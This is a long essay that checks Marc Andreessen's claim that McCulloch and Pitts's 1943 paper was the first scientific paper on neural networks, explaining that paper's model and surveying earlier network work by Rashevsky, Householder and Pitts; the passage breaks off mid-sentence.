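# Andreessen's claim that "the first scientific paper on neural networks" appeared in 1943

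## What Andreessen wrote and what the history does in his essay

On June 6, 2023, Marc Andreessen, an American software engineer turned venture capitalist, published *Why AI Will Save the World*, a long defense of artificial intelligence that ends with a short history of the field. Andreessen (2023) wrote that AI began in the 1940s together with the computer, and that "the first scientific paper on neural networks" appeared in 1943. He was referring to "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity", in which the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts used symbolic logic to describe networks of idealized nerve cells. Andreessen has since repeated the date in interviews, and at least one writer has taken it from him.

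Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape, at the University of Illinois. He later co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). By the time he wrote about AI, he had a lot of money invested in it. TIME, citing The Information, reported that the firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. Its investments totaled hundreds of millions of dollars and included OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the chatbot company Character.AI.

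Andreessen wrote the roughly 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. He argues that human intelligence has improved almost everything people care about and that AI will extend it, giving every child a patient tutor, every scientist a collaborator and everyone faster economic growth. He calls fear of AI a "moral panic" like those that met electric lighting, cars and radio. Some of the people who spread it, he says, are sincere reformers ("Baptists", after the campaigners for Prohibition), and others stand to profit from regulation ("Bootleggers"). He dismisses four feared harms: extinction, damage to society, mass unemployment and extreme inequality. He accepts a fifth, that criminals and hostile governments will misuse AI, and would answer it with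 existing laws and with AI used for defense. He thinks the greatest risk is that China gets ahead, so companies large and small should build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", and open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers.

### The closing passage

The history comes after all this, under the heading "Legends and Heroes". Andreessen introduces it as "two simple statements", one about the scientists of the past and one about the engineers of the present. The statement about the past contains four claims that a reader can check:

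- Work on AI "started in the 1940's", at the same time as the computer was invented.
- The first scientific paper on neural networks appeared in 1943.
- Neural networks are "the architecture of the AI we have today".
- "Entire generations of AI scientists" worked over the next 80 years, and many of them died "without seeing the payoff that we are receiving now".

One earlier scientific paper on neural networks would refute Andreessen's claim that the 1943 paper was the "first". It would not refute him if he had written "founding" or "most influential". His sentence about the scientists is more careful, since he says only that they died too soon "in many cases". It is also broader than the sentence before it, because he praises AI scientists in general, whether or not they worked on neural networks.

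Andreessen doesn't name McCulloch and Pitts or give their paper's title, but he links to a copy of it among the readings for a course at Carnegie Mellon University. The only other link in the passage goes to the Amazon listing for Thomas Rid's *Rise of the Machines*, a history of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). The copy is good evidence that the 1943 paper exists and of what is in it, but not that it was the first on the subject. A history could provide that evidence, but Andreessen cites Rid's book without a page number, and he gives no source for his claims about today's architecture and the scientists' careers.

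### Neural networks, training and the transformer

A neural network is a set of simple connected units, modeled on or inspired by nerve cells, in which each unit's output depends on the outputs it receives. In the networks behind today's AI, these outputs are numbers. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the strength of the connection it came through, adds the results, and applies a simple rule to the total. For example, if a unit receives 1 through a connection of strength 2 and 0.5 through a connection of strength −3, the total is 2 − 1.5, or 0.5. If the rule is to pass on positive totals and otherwise send zero, the unit sends 0.5. If the second connection's strength were −5 instead, the total would be −0.5 and the unit would send zero.

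A network's behavior therefore depends on its connection strengths, and training adjusts them using examples so that the outputs improve. The strengths usually start out random. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every strength slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with more examples, often billions of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the right answer is the next word or piece of a word. GPT-3, which OpenAI launched in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers of this kind (Mucci, Finio and Downie, 2024, *The history of AI*).

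The transformer, the "T" in GPT, is a kind of neural network that a team mostly at Google introduced in 2017. For each word in a passage, it calculates how much the surrounding words should count, so it treats "seal" differently near "ice" than near "envelope". As Hoeijmakers (2026) explains in *How we got here*, a blog post about the origins of ChatGPT, the transformer also lets much more of the training run in parallel. That made very large models practical.

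Today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network, so Andreessen is right that neural networks are the architecture of the AI most of his readers know. But a paper can be about neural networks without giving a method for training them, and such a paper would contain only part of what makes today's systems work.

### From legends to heroes

Andreessen calls the scientists "legends, every one", then turns to the engineers now building AI. Many are young, he writes, and "may have had grandparents or even great-grandparents involved" in creating the ideas. He says they work against "fear-mongering and doomerism" that would paint them as "reckless villains", and he calls them "heroes, every one". The phrase repeats his tribute to the dead scientists, with "heroes" in place of "legends", and the mention of grandparents makes a succession of ideas into something like a family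 line. He ends by promising that he and his firm will "back as many of them as we can", which for a venture capital firm means investing in their companies.

The passage's implied argument is roughly that AI is an old science, and the people who built it were admirable and went unrewarded. Today's engineers are carrying on their work, so they are admirable too, and anyone who calls them reckless is wrong. The last step doesn't follow, because people can carry on admirable work carelessly. Nuclear physics had a distinguished history by 1945, but nobody could use that history to judge whether a particular reactor was safe.

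The history makes AI seem old and respectable, and it gives the engineers a sort of inherited merit. But the field's age is little evidence of safety. People reasonably trust a technology they have lived with for a long time, but by Andreessen's own account most of those eighty years went by before the payoff. When he published the essay, ChatGPT had been public for about six months, which made up most of the public's experience with such systems.

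Andreessen makes his case for AI's safety in an earlier section. He argues there that AI is "math – code – computers", that people build, own and control it, and that it has no goals because it is not alive. He adds that those who fear extinction offer no testable hypothesis. None of these arguments depends on when neural network research began.

Some of the people Andreessen calls legends are also on the side he argues against. He concedes that some "true believers" in dangerous AI are "actual innovators of the technology", and the passage links to a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaving Google. As an example of an earlier AI panic, he links to an article about Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. If a place in the history of AI made a person's view of its safety more credible, Hinton's and Wiener's views would be more credible too.

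The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who posted an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, did not challenge the 1943 date. He objected to the word "hero", calling it an "absurd abuse of language". He also wrote that Andreessen attacks the motives of AI's critics but never examines his own, although "the more AI succeeds the more *he* gets paid". The technology newsletter Disconnect raised a related suspicion, that a16z had been one of the biggest promoters of crypto and was promoting AI now that crypto had collapsed.

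Jacobs seems right that Andreessen is inconsistent. Andreessen had written that anyone who takes a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger", and an investor in AI companies who campaigns against regulating them is no better by that standard. Jacobs is less convincing about the heroes. His examples of people who don't deserve to be called heroes are Sam Bankman-Fried and the founders of a crypto hedge fund. None of them was an AI engineer, and Andreessen had listed Bankman-Fried among the donors to the AI-risk movement.

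Andreessen's motive doesn't make his claim false. McCulloch and Pitts did publish their paper in 1943. Ben Thompson interviewed Andreessen a few weeks after the essay came out, for Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, and told him that he mostly avoided venture capitalists as guests because they tend to talk up what they own. Andreessen replied, with some irony, that everybody else was "pure as the driven snow". His essay has a better answer. He wrote of his opponents that it "isn't sufficient" to "impugn their motives", and that one has to consider their arguments too. By the same standard, his financial interest is a good reason to check the history, which is easy to do, but not to reject it unchecked.

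The history can also be defended as a tribute, since a writer can thank the dead without making an argument. Andreessen put it after his policy proposals, under its own heading. This defense works well for the legends but less well for the heroes. When he denies that the heroes are reckless, he is answering an accusation, and the history is most of what he offers there in their favor.

### The date in later interviews

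Andreessen has kept using the 1943 date and now bases more of his argument on it. In early 2025 he mentioned it on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* while discussing OpenAI and its Chinese competitor DeepSeek. He gave a fuller account in January 2026 on The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*, where he recommended *Rise of the Machines*. In the 1930s, he said, the inventors of the computer debated whether to model it on the adding machine or the human brain. The industry chose the adding machine, and the neural network became "the path not taken". A "rump movement", first called cybernetics and then artificial intelligence, kept working on the idea for eighty years, and "essentially it didn't work" until ChatGPT. In the essay he had presented AI and the computer simply as starting at the same time, but in this account he makes them rivals from the beginning.

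In April 2026, Andreessen called the current boom an "80 year overnight success" on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, in the episode *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw*. He said the "original neural network paper was 1943" and that what people are building today "derives from the original idea in 1943". He again spoke of researchers who retired or died and "never actually saw it work", this time naming Allen Newell and John McCarthy.

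Newell and McCarthy, whom Andreessen names, worked mainly on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and symbols written by people and was for decades the main rival of neural networks. Andreessen says in the same conversation that neural networks were controversial for 60 or 70 years, and also that the scientists who worked on AI over those decades were "fundamentally correct about what they were doing". If the neural network was the right architecture all along, that can't be true of everyone in the field, because many of its leading figures worked on symbolic AI instead.

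Andreessen also put the history to a new use, answering a host who asked whether another "AI winter" was coming, a collapse of interest and funding like those that ended earlier booms. He admitted that "this time is different" are supposed to be the most dangerous words in investing, but said the difference is that "now it's working". The eighty years of research are more relevant here than they were to safety, since a boom that draws on decades of research probably has more substance than one that doesn't. But the earlier booms also had decades of research behind them by the 1980s, and they still ended badly. The better evidence in the interview is that recent models can reason, write code and act as agents.

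The claim has broadened since 2023, when it concerned the first scientific paper on neural networks. Andreessen Horowitz's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), the firm's notice for the April episode, says AI itself has "its origins in 1943". Hoeijmakers, a Dutch digital strategist, took the date from the 2025 podcast and repeated it to his readers in November 2026, adding that McCulloch and Pitts were themselves building on earlier work in mathematics, logic and neuroscience.

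## What the 1943 paper contains and how far it resembles today's AI

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts set out to explain how the activity of nerve cells could amount to logical thought. They started from the observation that a nerve cell, or neuron, either sends a full impulse or sends nothing, just as a statement in logic is either true or false. They therefore treated each impulse as a statement that the conditions for it had just occurred. If neuron C fires only when A and B have both fired, its impulse means "A fired and B fired", and a network of such neurons can work through a chain of reasoning.

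McCulloch had been looking for something like this for almost twenty years. According to Piccinini's *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (2004), McCulloch began in the mid-1920s by imagining "psychons", the smallest possible mental events, which either happen or don't. In 1929 it occurred to him that psychons might be the impulses of single neurons. He then got stuck on closed loops of neurons, where an event seemed to be one of its own causes. Pitts, who had studied logic with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, worked out most of the solution after he and McCulloch met around the end of 1941, using techniques that McCulloch later admitted he didn't understand.

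### The assumptions and the firing rule

The theory rests on five assumptions about neurons and the synapses, or junctions, between them:

1. A neuron fires fully or not at all.
2. A fixed number of synapses must be active at nearly the same time to make a neuron fire, whatever it did before and wherever on the neuron they lie.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at each synapse.
4. An active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing at that moment.
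5. The structure of the net doesn't change.

The third assumption lets time advance in equal steps, so that what each neuron does depends only on the step before. In modern notation, close to that of Dehghani (2026), in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, the firing rule for neuron i is:

**xᵢ(t+1) = 1 if Σⱼ xⱼ(t) ≥ θᵢ and xₖ(t) = 0 for every k; otherwise xᵢ(t+1) = 0**

Here x is 1 for a neuron that fires and 0 for one that doesn't, j runs over the neurons that excite neuron i, k runs over those that inhibit it, and θᵢ is its threshold. (In the 1943 wording the total must exceed the threshold instead of reaching it. Since the totals are whole numbers, this only changes which number one writes down for the threshold.)

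In the 1943 paper's model, a neuron with a threshold of 2, two excitatory inputs and one inhibitory input fires when both excitatory inputs have just fired and the inhibitory one has not. If the inhibitory input fires, the neuron stays silent, however many excitatory inputs it has. In today's networks, a negative connection only subtracts from the total, so enough positive input can outweigh it. The 1943 paper has a crude counterpart to connection strength, because one neuron can have several synapses on another, and its impulse then counts once for each synapse.

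McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons were more complicated than those in their model. They described how a neuron's excitability drops after an impulse and then recovers, and they wrote that experiments had not yet settled whether inhibition blocks firing or only makes it harder. They responded by proving equivalence theorems, one of which shows that if inhibition only raises the threshold, a net of the model's neurons can still give the same results, though perhaps more slowly. This is a good defense of the logic but weaker as biology, because it shows that a substitute net is possible without showing how the real one works.

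### A cold touch felt as heat

The paper's worked example is an illusion. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, a person feels heat, but if it stays there longer, the person feels only cold. McCulloch and Pitts assigned neuron 1 to the skin's heat receptor, neuron 2 to its cold receptor, and neurons 3 and 4 to the sensations of heat and cold. With N₂(t) standing for "neuron 2 fires at time t", they required:

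**Heat: N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) or [N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2)]**

**Cold: N₄(t) = N₂(t−2) and N₂(t−1)**

So the heat neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The cold neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. The table shows how the net responds to a cold touch lasting one step and another lasting four. The heat receptor never fires in either case.

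| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brief cold:** cold receptor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Lasting cold:** cold receptor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cold neuron | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The brief touch produces heat and no cold, and the lasting touch produces cold with no warmth beforehand, both as intended. But with the lasting touch, the heat neuron also fires once at step 7, after the cold has ended. McCulloch and Pitts didn't mention this. Their formula depends on only two moments, so it can't distinguish the end of a long cold spell from the end of a short one.

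To build the net, McCulloch and Pitts worked outward from the innermost part of each formula. They added one neuron that repeats the cold receptor's signal a step late, and another that fires if this delayed signal arrives when the receptor has stopped firing. The second neuron excites the heat neuron. The cold neuron fires when the delayed signal and the receptor's current signal arrive together. McCulloch and Pitts chose every connection by hand to fit a description they had already written, and used no data to adjust them. They offered the net as one possible mechanism and noted that other mechanisms could produce the same illusion.

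The stray firing at step 7 is a typical mistake in hand-built nets. The logician Stephen Kleene joked about a similar one in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951). He imagined shipboard robots designed to jump overboard if they had smelled no rat for three hours and then saw land. At their installation ceremony they all jumped almost at once, because a net that has just been switched on is in the same state as one that has smelled nothing for a long time.

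### What the nets can and cannot compute

McCulloch and Pitts showed that for any net without loops, one can write a logical expression for each neuron that states which earlier firings of the inputs make it fire. They also showed that one can build a net that behaves as described by any expression made of statements such as "neuron 2 fired three steps ago", joined by "and", "or" and "and not".

McCulloch and Pitts didn't allow "not" by itself, since a neuron that needs excitation can't fire when all its inputs are silent. Dehghani gets around this by adding a neuron that fires at every step. It excites a second neuron, which the input inhibits, so the second neuron fires exactly when the input was silent. With that addition, nets can compute every true-or-false function of a finite number of inputs.

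A single unit can't be made to fire only when exactly one of its two inputs fires, even if its connections can have any positive or negative strength. To fire for either input alone, each connection must be at least as strong as the threshold, and the threshold must be above zero so that the unit doesn't fire when neither input does. The two connections together then exceed the threshold, so the unit also fires when both inputs do. Two stages of units solve the problem. In the first stage, one unit fires when at least one input does, and another fires only when both do. In the second stage, a unit fires if the first of these fired and the other didn't. Today's networks also get much of their power from stacking layers of units that can do little individually.

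The construction guarantees that a suitable net exists, but the net may be very large. In Kleene's example with two inputs and three time steps, the general method requires recognizing 40 separate firing patterns, while a much smaller net does the same job. For complicated functions, the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Loops give a net memory. If a neuron excites itself strongly enough, a single impulse from outside makes it fire at every later step. Its firing then shows that the impulse came, but not when. A neuron's firing can therefore depend on events indefinitely far in the past, whereas in a net without loops it depends only on a fixed number of recent steps. McCulloch and Pitts concluded from this that our knowledge of the world is "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time".

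This half of the paper is much less solid. Piccinini calls it "almost impenetrable" and says it contains errors. Kleene found it obscure, came across an apparent counterexample to one of its formulas and started over. He proved that nets with loops can recognize exactly the patterns he called "regular events", such as an input having fired an odd number of times. But no fixed net can check, over an unlimited period, whether two inputs have fired equally often, because the difference between the counts can exceed the number of states the net has.

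That limit means the paper's nets are not equivalent to Turing machines, contrary to a common belief. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A net of N neurons, with or without loops, has at most 2ᴺ states, so a net of ten has at most 1,024. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a net would match a Turing machine if it had a tape and the means to read and write on it, and that without them even a net with loops could do only part of what the machine does. They called these results "easily shown" but gave no proof.

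As Piccinini points out, McCulloch helped to spread the mistake. In a 1948 letter he wrote that the paper showed that such nets "can compute any computable number", without mentioning the tape. But Rabin and Scott later counted the nerve nets, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, among finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states, which "cannot do as much as Turing machines". Real computers also have limited memory, and Rabin and Scott didn't consider finiteness much of a defect because they thought it made the automata a better approximation to a physical machine.

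### Learning without training

The 1943 paper covers learning, which McCulloch and Pitts described as a permanent change in the net, after which a stimulus that used to have no effect has one. They also proposed a simple mechanism. Some connections are inactive at first, but if the sending neuron is active just when the receiving neuron fires, the connection permanently becomes an ordinary synapse.

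McCulloch and Pitts introduced changeable synapses in order to show that their theory could do without them. Their fifth assumption was that the structure of the net never changes, which they knew to be false of real nervous systems, so they argued that a fixed net with loops can do whatever a net with changeable synapses can (their Theorem 7). Suppose a dog salivates at food and comes to salivate at a bell that has rung while it was being fed. One can model this with a connection that forms when bell and food coincide. One can also model it with fixed connections, including a loop that becomes active when bell and food coincide and stays active forever. The salivation neuron then fires if there was food one time step earlier, or if the bell rang one step earlier and the loop is active.

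McCulloch and Pitts didn't think animals really learn this way. They wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation", and pointed out that learning survives sleep, anesthesia and coma. They wanted to show that their logic would still apply to a brain that learns.

McCulloch and Pitts's mechanism is very different from training. It turns on a connection when two neurons are active together, whether or not the result is useful. Nobody compares the output with a right answer, so there is no error to reduce. The equivalence theorem doesn't help fit a net to examples either, because the designer must already know what the net should do. Dehghani therefore rejects the statement that the paper introduced learning in neural networks.

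### Why a hard threshold is difficult to train

The 1943 neuron is also poorly suited to the method that trains today's networks. That method adjusts each connection according to the slope of the error, meaning how much the error would change if the connection's strength changed slightly. Suppose a neuron has a single input, fixed at 1, and a connection of strength w. Its output is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as w increases. If w starts at 0, the output is 0.5. If the right answer is 1 and the error is half the square of the difference, the error is 0.125.

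The slope of the error is then −(1 − 0.5) × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or −0.125. Because the slope is negative, increasing w reduces the error. If the training program increases w by 0.125, the output rises to about 0.531 and the error falls to about 0.110. The program can repeat this step to reduce the error further.

If a hard threshold replaces the curve, the neuron outputs 1 when w is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. At both w = 0 and w = 0.125, the output is 0 and the error is 0.5. The slope there is zero, so the program doesn't change w, even though raising it to 1 would give the right answer. At w = 1, where the output jumps, the slope is undefined.

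A program can still train a single layer of hard-threshold units without slopes, by adjusting the connections whenever an answer is wrong. Engineers can train nets with several layers by treating the step as if it were smooth when they calculate slopes. But McCulloch and Pitts needed neither method, because they weren't trying to fit a net to data.

The main later steps were the perceptron, a network with adjustable connections that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, and backpropagation, a way of calculating slopes through many layers that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986. The transformer followed in 2017.

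### How much of the design survives

A transformer and a 1943 net both consist of many simple operations whose results feed into further operations, and in both the behavior depends mostly on the connections. They differ in almost every other way. Signals in a transformer are graded numbers, while those in the 1943 net are all 0 or 1. This makes the 1943 net closer to the circuits of an ordinary digital computer, and John von Neumann used the paper's methods to describe one. Olshausen and Hillar, in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, contrast the digital computer, which runs on strings of 1s and 0s, with the neural network, which transforms graded values by multiplication and thresholding, but they trace both to the 1943 paper. If they are right, the paper did influence AI, but its influence is not specific to neural networks.

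The connections have different origins too. McCulloch and Pitts could explain the purpose of each connection in the six-neuron heat net. Nobody chose GPT-3's billions of connection strengths one by one, and researchers still struggle to work out what individual ones do. The transformer's way of weighing words against each other has no counterpart in the 1943 paper, where an impulse always counts the same at a given synapse. A transformer also doesn't need loops of neurons to keep track of the past. It works from the text so far, including the words it has already produced, which is a little more like using a tape.

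The neurons in the 1943 paper perform logical operations. Each firing corresponds to a statement that is either true or false, and a net with the same inputs and starting state always reaches the same result. A language model outputs probabilities learned from text. It can write out a logical argument, but it isn't built to follow the rules of logic and sometimes breaks them.

McCulloch and Pitts also had a different purpose, which was to propose a theory of the brain. They ended with advice for psychiatrists, including the claim that a patient's history is never necessary for a prognosis. The theory had little success as brain science. Piccinini writes that it offered no testable predictions and that neurophysiologists largely ignored it, while mathematicians and engineers took up its methods. Engineers judge a transformer by how well it performs, whether or not brains work the same way.

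Andreessen's phrase "the architecture of the AI we have today" is therefore accurate only if "architecture" is meant broadly, as a network of simple units that combine their inputs and pass on the results. McCulloch and Pitts described such a network, but their 1943 paper doesn't include the graded signals, trained connections or transformer's way of relating words that current models use. The broad sense is the natural one in the essay, where he applies the phrase to neural networks in general. His 2026 statement that what people are building "derives from the original idea in 1943" is harder to defend, because the idea of training a network from examples is at least as important and came from elsewhere.

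The broad sense of "neural network" also weakens the claim that the paper was the first. If a mathematical description of a network of simple nerve-like units is enough, earlier models also qualify, including one that Pitts published alone in 1942.

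## What had been published on neural networks before 1943

Nicolas Rashevsky, a Ukrainian-born physicist, was publishing equations for nerves ten years before McCulloch and Pitts published their 1943 paper. He moved to the United States in 1924 and worked at the Westinghouse laboratories, where he studied how droplets split when they grow too large. This work got him interested in how living cells divide, and he later turned to nerves. In *(Physio)logical Circuits*, a history of the ideas behind the 1943 paper, Abraham (2002) dates Rashevsky's main theory of nerve excitation to 1933.

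### Rashevsky's equations

Rashevsky supposed that a stimulus makes a nerve fiber produce two substances, one exciting and one inhibiting. Each builds up in proportion to the stimulus and drains away in proportion to its excess over its resting level. Let E and I be the amounts of the two substances, E₀ and I₀ their resting levels, and S the strength of the stimulus. The theory then consists of two linear differential equations and a threshold:

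**dE/dt = aS − b(E − E₀)**

**dI/dt = cS − d(I − I₀)**

**The fiber is active while E > I**

At rest the fiber has more of the inhibiting substance, so it is silent. Suppose E₀ is 0, I₀ is 1, a is 2, b is 1, c is 0.2 and d is 0.1, and a constant stimulus of 1 begins at time 0. E rises quickly toward 2, while I rises slowly from 1 toward 3. E overtakes I at about time 0.9, and I catches up at about time 6.9. The fiber then falls silent even though the stimulus continues.

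Real fibers often fire repeatedly under a constant stimulus, which the theory didn't seem to predict. Householder showed in *Studies in the Mathematical Theory of Excitation* that a more general version could produce repeated firing if each substance also affected the other's rate of change.

These equations describe a single fiber. The physiologist H. A. Blair had published a version with only one substance in 1932, and it would be odd to call that a paper on neural networks. Rashevsky went further by connecting fibers. As Piccinini explains, he assumed that incoming fibers excite and inhibit the next fiber, and that these effects together determine how often it sends impulses. He proposed different arrangements of fibers as mechanisms for conditioned reflexes, judging that one thing is larger than another, and rational thought. Abraham cites a 1936 paper by Rashevsky on simple networks,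 and Rashevsky's book *Mathematical Biophysics* (1938) has several chapters on them.

Rashevsky had moved to the University of Chicago in 1934, where he gathered a group of students and did almost no experiments. Abraham retells a story that when the head of the physiology department asked to see his apparatus, Rashevsky answered, "What apparatus? I am a mathematical biologist." Abraham (2004) reports in *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics* that many physiologists struggled to connect his idealized models with their laboratory work.

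Rashevsky's students needed somewhere to publish, so in 1939 he founded the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*. McCulloch and Pitts published their paper there in December 1943. McCulloch later said they could do so "thanks to Rashevsky's defense of logical and mathematical ideas in biology".

### Householder's graded units

Alston Householder, a mathematician in Rashevsky's group, published the first of four papers on networks in June 1941. Householder (1941), in *A theory of steady-state activity in nerve-fiber networks*, and in the papers that followed, studied the patterns of activity that a network can sustain under constant stimulation. He used a simple rule for each fiber. If s is the total stimulation, h the threshold and a the slope, then:

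**output = 0 if s ≤ h; output = a(s − h) if s > h**

A fiber with a threshold of 3 and a slope of 2 sends nothing if the stimulation is 2. If the stimulation is 5, it exceeds the threshold by 2, and the fiber sends 4.

Engineers now call this shape a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and it is one of the most popular units in artificial networks. The encyclopedia entry *Rectified linear unit* credits Householder with its first use. In this respect his fibers are closer to today's units than the all-or-none neurons of 1943. The fibers' output is graded above the threshold, so the slope-based training that fails with a hard threshold can work. Householder was trying to describe nerves, and he didn't fit his networks to examples.

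### Pitts's own papers

Pitts joined Rashevsky's group in about 1940 and took up Householder's problem while still a teenager. He published "Some Observations on the Simple Neuron Circuit" in the *Bulletin*'s third issue of 1942. "The Linear Theory of Neuron Networks" (1942), in the next issue, extended the theory to networks of any shape. Pitts kept Householder's rule but added a limit beyond which more stimulation produces no more output.

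A fiber that excites itself through a loop shows why the limit matters. Suppose its threshold is 2, its slope is 0.5, and it receives a constant 3 from outside. It first sends back 0.5, which raises its total stimulation to 3.5. It then sends back 0.75, and the total approaches 4, the level at which it sends back exactly 1. If the slope is 2 instead, the total goes from 3 to 5, 9 and 17, and under Householder's rule it would grow forever. But if the output stops rising once the stimulation reaches 10, the fiber can send back at most 16, and the total settles at 19.

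In a larger network, nobody knows in advance which chains of fibers will be silent, at their limit or in between. Pitts proposed considering every combination, solving the linear equations for each, and keeping the solutions consistent with the combination assumed. Ten chains have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Pitts called the procedure "rather laborious", but thought one could settle most cases at a glance.

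The sequel, *The Linear Theory of Neuron Networks* (Pitts, 1943), appeared in the first issue of 1943. In it, Pitts asked how activity changes over time and which steady states survive a small disturbance. He divided time into equal steps, and Piccinini compares this assumption to the one in the December paper. Pitts also posed what he called the inverse network problem of constructing a network that produces a given pattern of activity. He solved it for a limited class of patterns and expected further work on it to yield the "most fruitful and practically useful results". Later that year, he and McCulloch solved a similar problem for all-or-none neurons by showing how to build a net from a logical formula.

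Pitts had therefore published three papers on circuits or networks of neurons before the 1943 paper, all in the same journal, and two had "neuron networks" in the title. This is the simplest refutation of Andreessen's "first", because it doesn't depend on how one interprets Rashevsky.

By the end of 1943, Rashevsky's methods were familiar enough to parody. The issue that contains "A Logical Calculus" also contains a mathematical theory of psychosis by Pitts and his friend Jerome Lettvin, with differential equations for the intensity of a patient's emotion and activity. According to Piccinini, the theory was a prank, and Lettvin said nobody got the joke.

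### What historians credit to whom

Piccinini writes that in 1943 there was already "a lively community of biophysicists doing mathematical work on neural networks". In a later blog post, *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, he says that Rashevsky and his group started the mathematical theory of such networks, and calls it a popular misconception that McCulloch and Pitts proposed the first one.

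Hoffmann (2015), in *The Dawn of Mathematical Biology*, credits Rashevsky with the first mathematical descriptions of both nerves and networks of nerves, and says that historians and philosophers have largely neglected him. According to Hoffmann, Rashevsky combined the two differential equations with a threshold and proposed that connecting such model neurons could produce complex behavior, perhaps even that of a whole human brain.

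Hoffmann is right about the order of events, but it is less certain that Rashevsky was first. Hoffmann relies for this claim on Robert Rosen, Rashevsky's student, and even Rosen writes only that Rashevsky was "apparently" first. The 1933 equations also describe only one fiber, so 1936 is a safer date for a theory of networks, which is still seven years before McCulloch and Pitts.

Andreessen's phrase "scientific paper" doesn't require mathematics, so taken literally it would include even older work. In 1930 the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie proposed that nerve activity traveling around closed loops could explain memory. In 1938 the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó published diagrams of looped circuits that control eye movements. *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024) reproduces some of them. But few readers would take Andreessen to mean studies of anatomy, and the mathematical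 papers are enough to refute his claim.

McCulloch and Pitts were proposing a theory of the brain, and Rashevsky and Householder were also modeling real nerves. One might take "neural network" in an essay on AI to mean only an artificial one, but that definition would exclude the 1943 paper along with the earlier work.

The 1943 paper may have helped to obscure its predecessors. Abraham points out that McCulloch and Pitts cited only mathematicians and logicians, and Pitts didn't mention his own earlier papers on networks. But they weren't hiding the connection. In a short note in the same issue, they and Herbert Landahl, another member of Rashevsky's group, tried to express Rashevsky's exciting and inhibiting quantities in terms of the new theory.

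Piccinini and Abraham both see McCulloch and Pitts's use of logic as new. Piccinini found that nobody in Rashevsky's group, including Pitts, had described networks in terms of logic or computation before McCulloch arrived. McCulloch and Pitts also connected their nets to Turing's theory of computation, which no one had used before to explain the mind. Claude Shannon had already applied symbolic logic to machines, showing in 1938 that it could describe electrical switching circuits.

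### The case for 1943

Many researchers still start the history of neural networks with McCulloch and Pitts, and some of them know the earlier work well. Cowan, in *Neural networks*, dates the field's modern era from the 1943 paper. He also describes Chicago as already a center of neural network research, mainly because of Rashevsky's group, and says that Pitts was working on networks before he met McCulloch. More specifically, he claims that the 1943 nets were the first designed to perform particular logical tasks. None of this conflicts with Piccinini, since a field can exist before its modern era.

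Oliver Selfridge, an early researcher in machine pattern recognition, called the 1943 paper the first AI paper. His claim differs from Andreessen's and is harder to refute by citing the earlier papers on nerve networks. Rashevsky had proposed mechanisms for reasoning, but he didn't treat thinking as computation, which was the idea early AI researchers needed.

Rashevsky came to think McCulloch and Pitts had made an advance. According to Abraham, he later wrote that logic was a "better mathematical tool" than differential equations for representing neural activity. Many brain theorists disagreed and, as Piccinini notes, went back to differential equations after 1943.

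Lettvin makes a bolder claim in *Warren and Walter*, where he describes the 1943 paper as the first theory, and so far the only one, to generate "a mental-like process from a nervous-like mechanism". This is hard to accept, because Rashevsky had already proposed nerve mechanisms for learning and thinking in his 1938 book. These may have been poor, but the 1943 paper wasn't successful as brain science either. Lettvin was also a close friend of McCulloch and Pitts, and Piccinini has found other historical mistakes of his.

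### Does linear regression count?

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argues that linear regression, which Adrien-Marie Legendre and Carl Friedrich Gauss developed around 1800, is already a simple neural network. Regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding the results, as a unit in a network does with its connection strengths. Unlike the 1943 nets, it is also trained, in the sense that its coefficients are set to minimize the squared errors on known examples.

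The mathematics is correct, but the definition is too broad for most historians, who begin with models of nerves. Legendre and Gauss were fitting measurements, and this definition would make much of ordinary statistics neural network research. Regression also has no threshold, so connecting several regressions adds nothing. If one unit doubles its input and the next triples the result, a single unit that multiplies by six gives the same output. With a threshold between them, as in Householder's networks, one such unit could not replace the two.

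Which work came first therefore depends on what one requires of a neural network:

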